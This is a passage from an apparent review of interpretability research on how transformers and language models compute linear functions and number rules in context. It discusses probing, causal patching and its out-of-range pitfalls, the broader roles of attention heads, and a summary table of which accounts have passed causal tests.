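The output positions therefore take only the value of D from this position, even though a probe can read the quotient there. Consistent with this, a search for the attention connections that matter found that information about N, B and D mostly travels separately to the output positions, where the model combines it.

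Darade and Thorat's result covers only one place where the formula's quantities can be read and one route by which information leaves it. This leaves open whether the network computes the formula at the output positions, which they did not analyse in detail. They suggest that the quantities may appear in the place they studied because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position can also run at others where its result is not used.

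Probes could also read some of the quantities from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. A network with random weights still mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can sometimes combine these mixtures into the desired quantity. Probing an untrained copy is therefore a useful control. Akyürek and colleagues used a trained control model instead, so their comparison does not separate what training added from what the architecture already provided.

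The weight vector w may likewise be readable from the network's activations without the network using it to make predictions. One could test this by taking the activations at the output positions of a prompt with one w, inserting them into a prompt with a different w, and checking whether the prediction for a new query matches the inserted w.

### Readable in the network but missing from the answer

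Language models also contain correct information that their answers do not reflect. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² and 580). A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right for 94.8% of the pairs, but the model's own answers were right for only 55.1%. In all seven open models they tested, the probes were over 90% accurate, while the models' answers were between 50% and 70% accurate.

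Part of this gap comes from training, because the probe learned the task from labelled comparisons while the model saw one example in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. But the original models did not use the comparison well, and two of them almost always chose the second number. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the comparison becomes readable too late for the remaining layers to use it. They also note that probing can show that a model represents information, but not that the model uses it.

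Causal tests sometimes show that a model uses a quantity that a probe can read from its activations. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) shifted activations along the direction that a probe had found for a number's value. The answer changed as intended in up to 73% of cases, with the best result in layers 14 to 19. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) instead searches for the part of the network that computes a quantity, then removes that part and checks whether the behaviour changes.

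### Patches that leave the normal range

A weakness of interventions is that they can create activations the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports this for a wide range of methods. It mentions experiments that multiply a feature's normal value by up to 15. Such changes can be harmless, but they can also trigger behaviour that does not occur in ordinary runs.

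For example, suppose a signal s normally lies between 0 and 1, and a later MLP unit computes max(0, s − 3). The unit outputs 0 in ordinary runs. If a researcher multiplies s by 6, s can reach 6, where the unit outputs 3. That output may change the model's answer, even though the unit normally has no effect on it.

This matters for the finding that a single head in Llama-3 can convey k as well as 33 heads together, because that result depends on scaling the head's output to six times its normal strength. The tests of the three heads without such scaling are better evidence. The number-sequence experiment inserted real activations at their normal strength, but combined them with activations from a list of identical numbers, which does not happen in any ordinary prompt.

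Researchers disagree about how often such interventions mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the debate, including work by Wu and colleagues that disputes how common dormant pathways are. Its researchers also gave a pretrained model artificial pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts. They therefore know which interventions succeed by the wrong route and can score methods for detecting these cases. The paper also cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. For linear functions, this favours small changes, such as replacing k = 17 with k = 18, over patching into a very different prompt.

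### The same heads on ordinary text

Even a sound causal test on one task may mislead us about what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. They conclude from this and earlier work that a head's behaviour on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

One attention head, already known for measuring the width of a line of text, also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. Another appears to find relevant content earlier in the text and help the model repeat it. This head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were such questions.

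These are a few case studies, so they don't establish how common the problem is. They also don't contradict the experiments on number rules, since a head can be necessary for adding k and do other things in other contexts. But the heads that carry k in Llama-3 may have a more general function, such as collecting whatever the examples have in common, and an experiment that uses only sums could not reveal that function.

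### Which accounts have passed a causal test

The accounts of linear functions differ greatly in how directly researchers have tested them:

| Account | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer takes a gradient step | Comparison of the weights themselves | Close match |
| Deeper regression-trained networks run gradient descent or Newton's method | Predictions and layer readouts | No causal test of the steps |
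| Regression-trained networks compute Xᵀy and then w | Probes | Readable only |
| A two-layer network divides by the input variance | Correlation with a normalisation factor | No causal test |
| Small networks use the slope w | Changing w in the activations | Passed in 4 of 25 networks, partly in 5 |
| Llama-3 carries an added constant in three heads | Ablation and added vectors | Passed, but accuracy without the heads is still 43% |
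| Llama 3.1 retrieves a difference and adds it | Patching | Passed on sequences it continued correctly |
| Gemma-2 adds 1 through six heads | Path patching and ablation | Passed |

In language models, the accounts that have passed testing all concern rules that add a number. For a rule with both a slope and an intercept, the evidence is the informal patching experiment on y = 2x + 3, which gives no accuracy figures. A proper test would need to change only the slope. For instance, in a prompt that follows 3x + 2, an intervention that changes the slope to 2 should change the answer for the query 4 from 14 to 10, and the answer for the query 5 from 17 to 12. Shifting the answer by a constant could not produce both changes.
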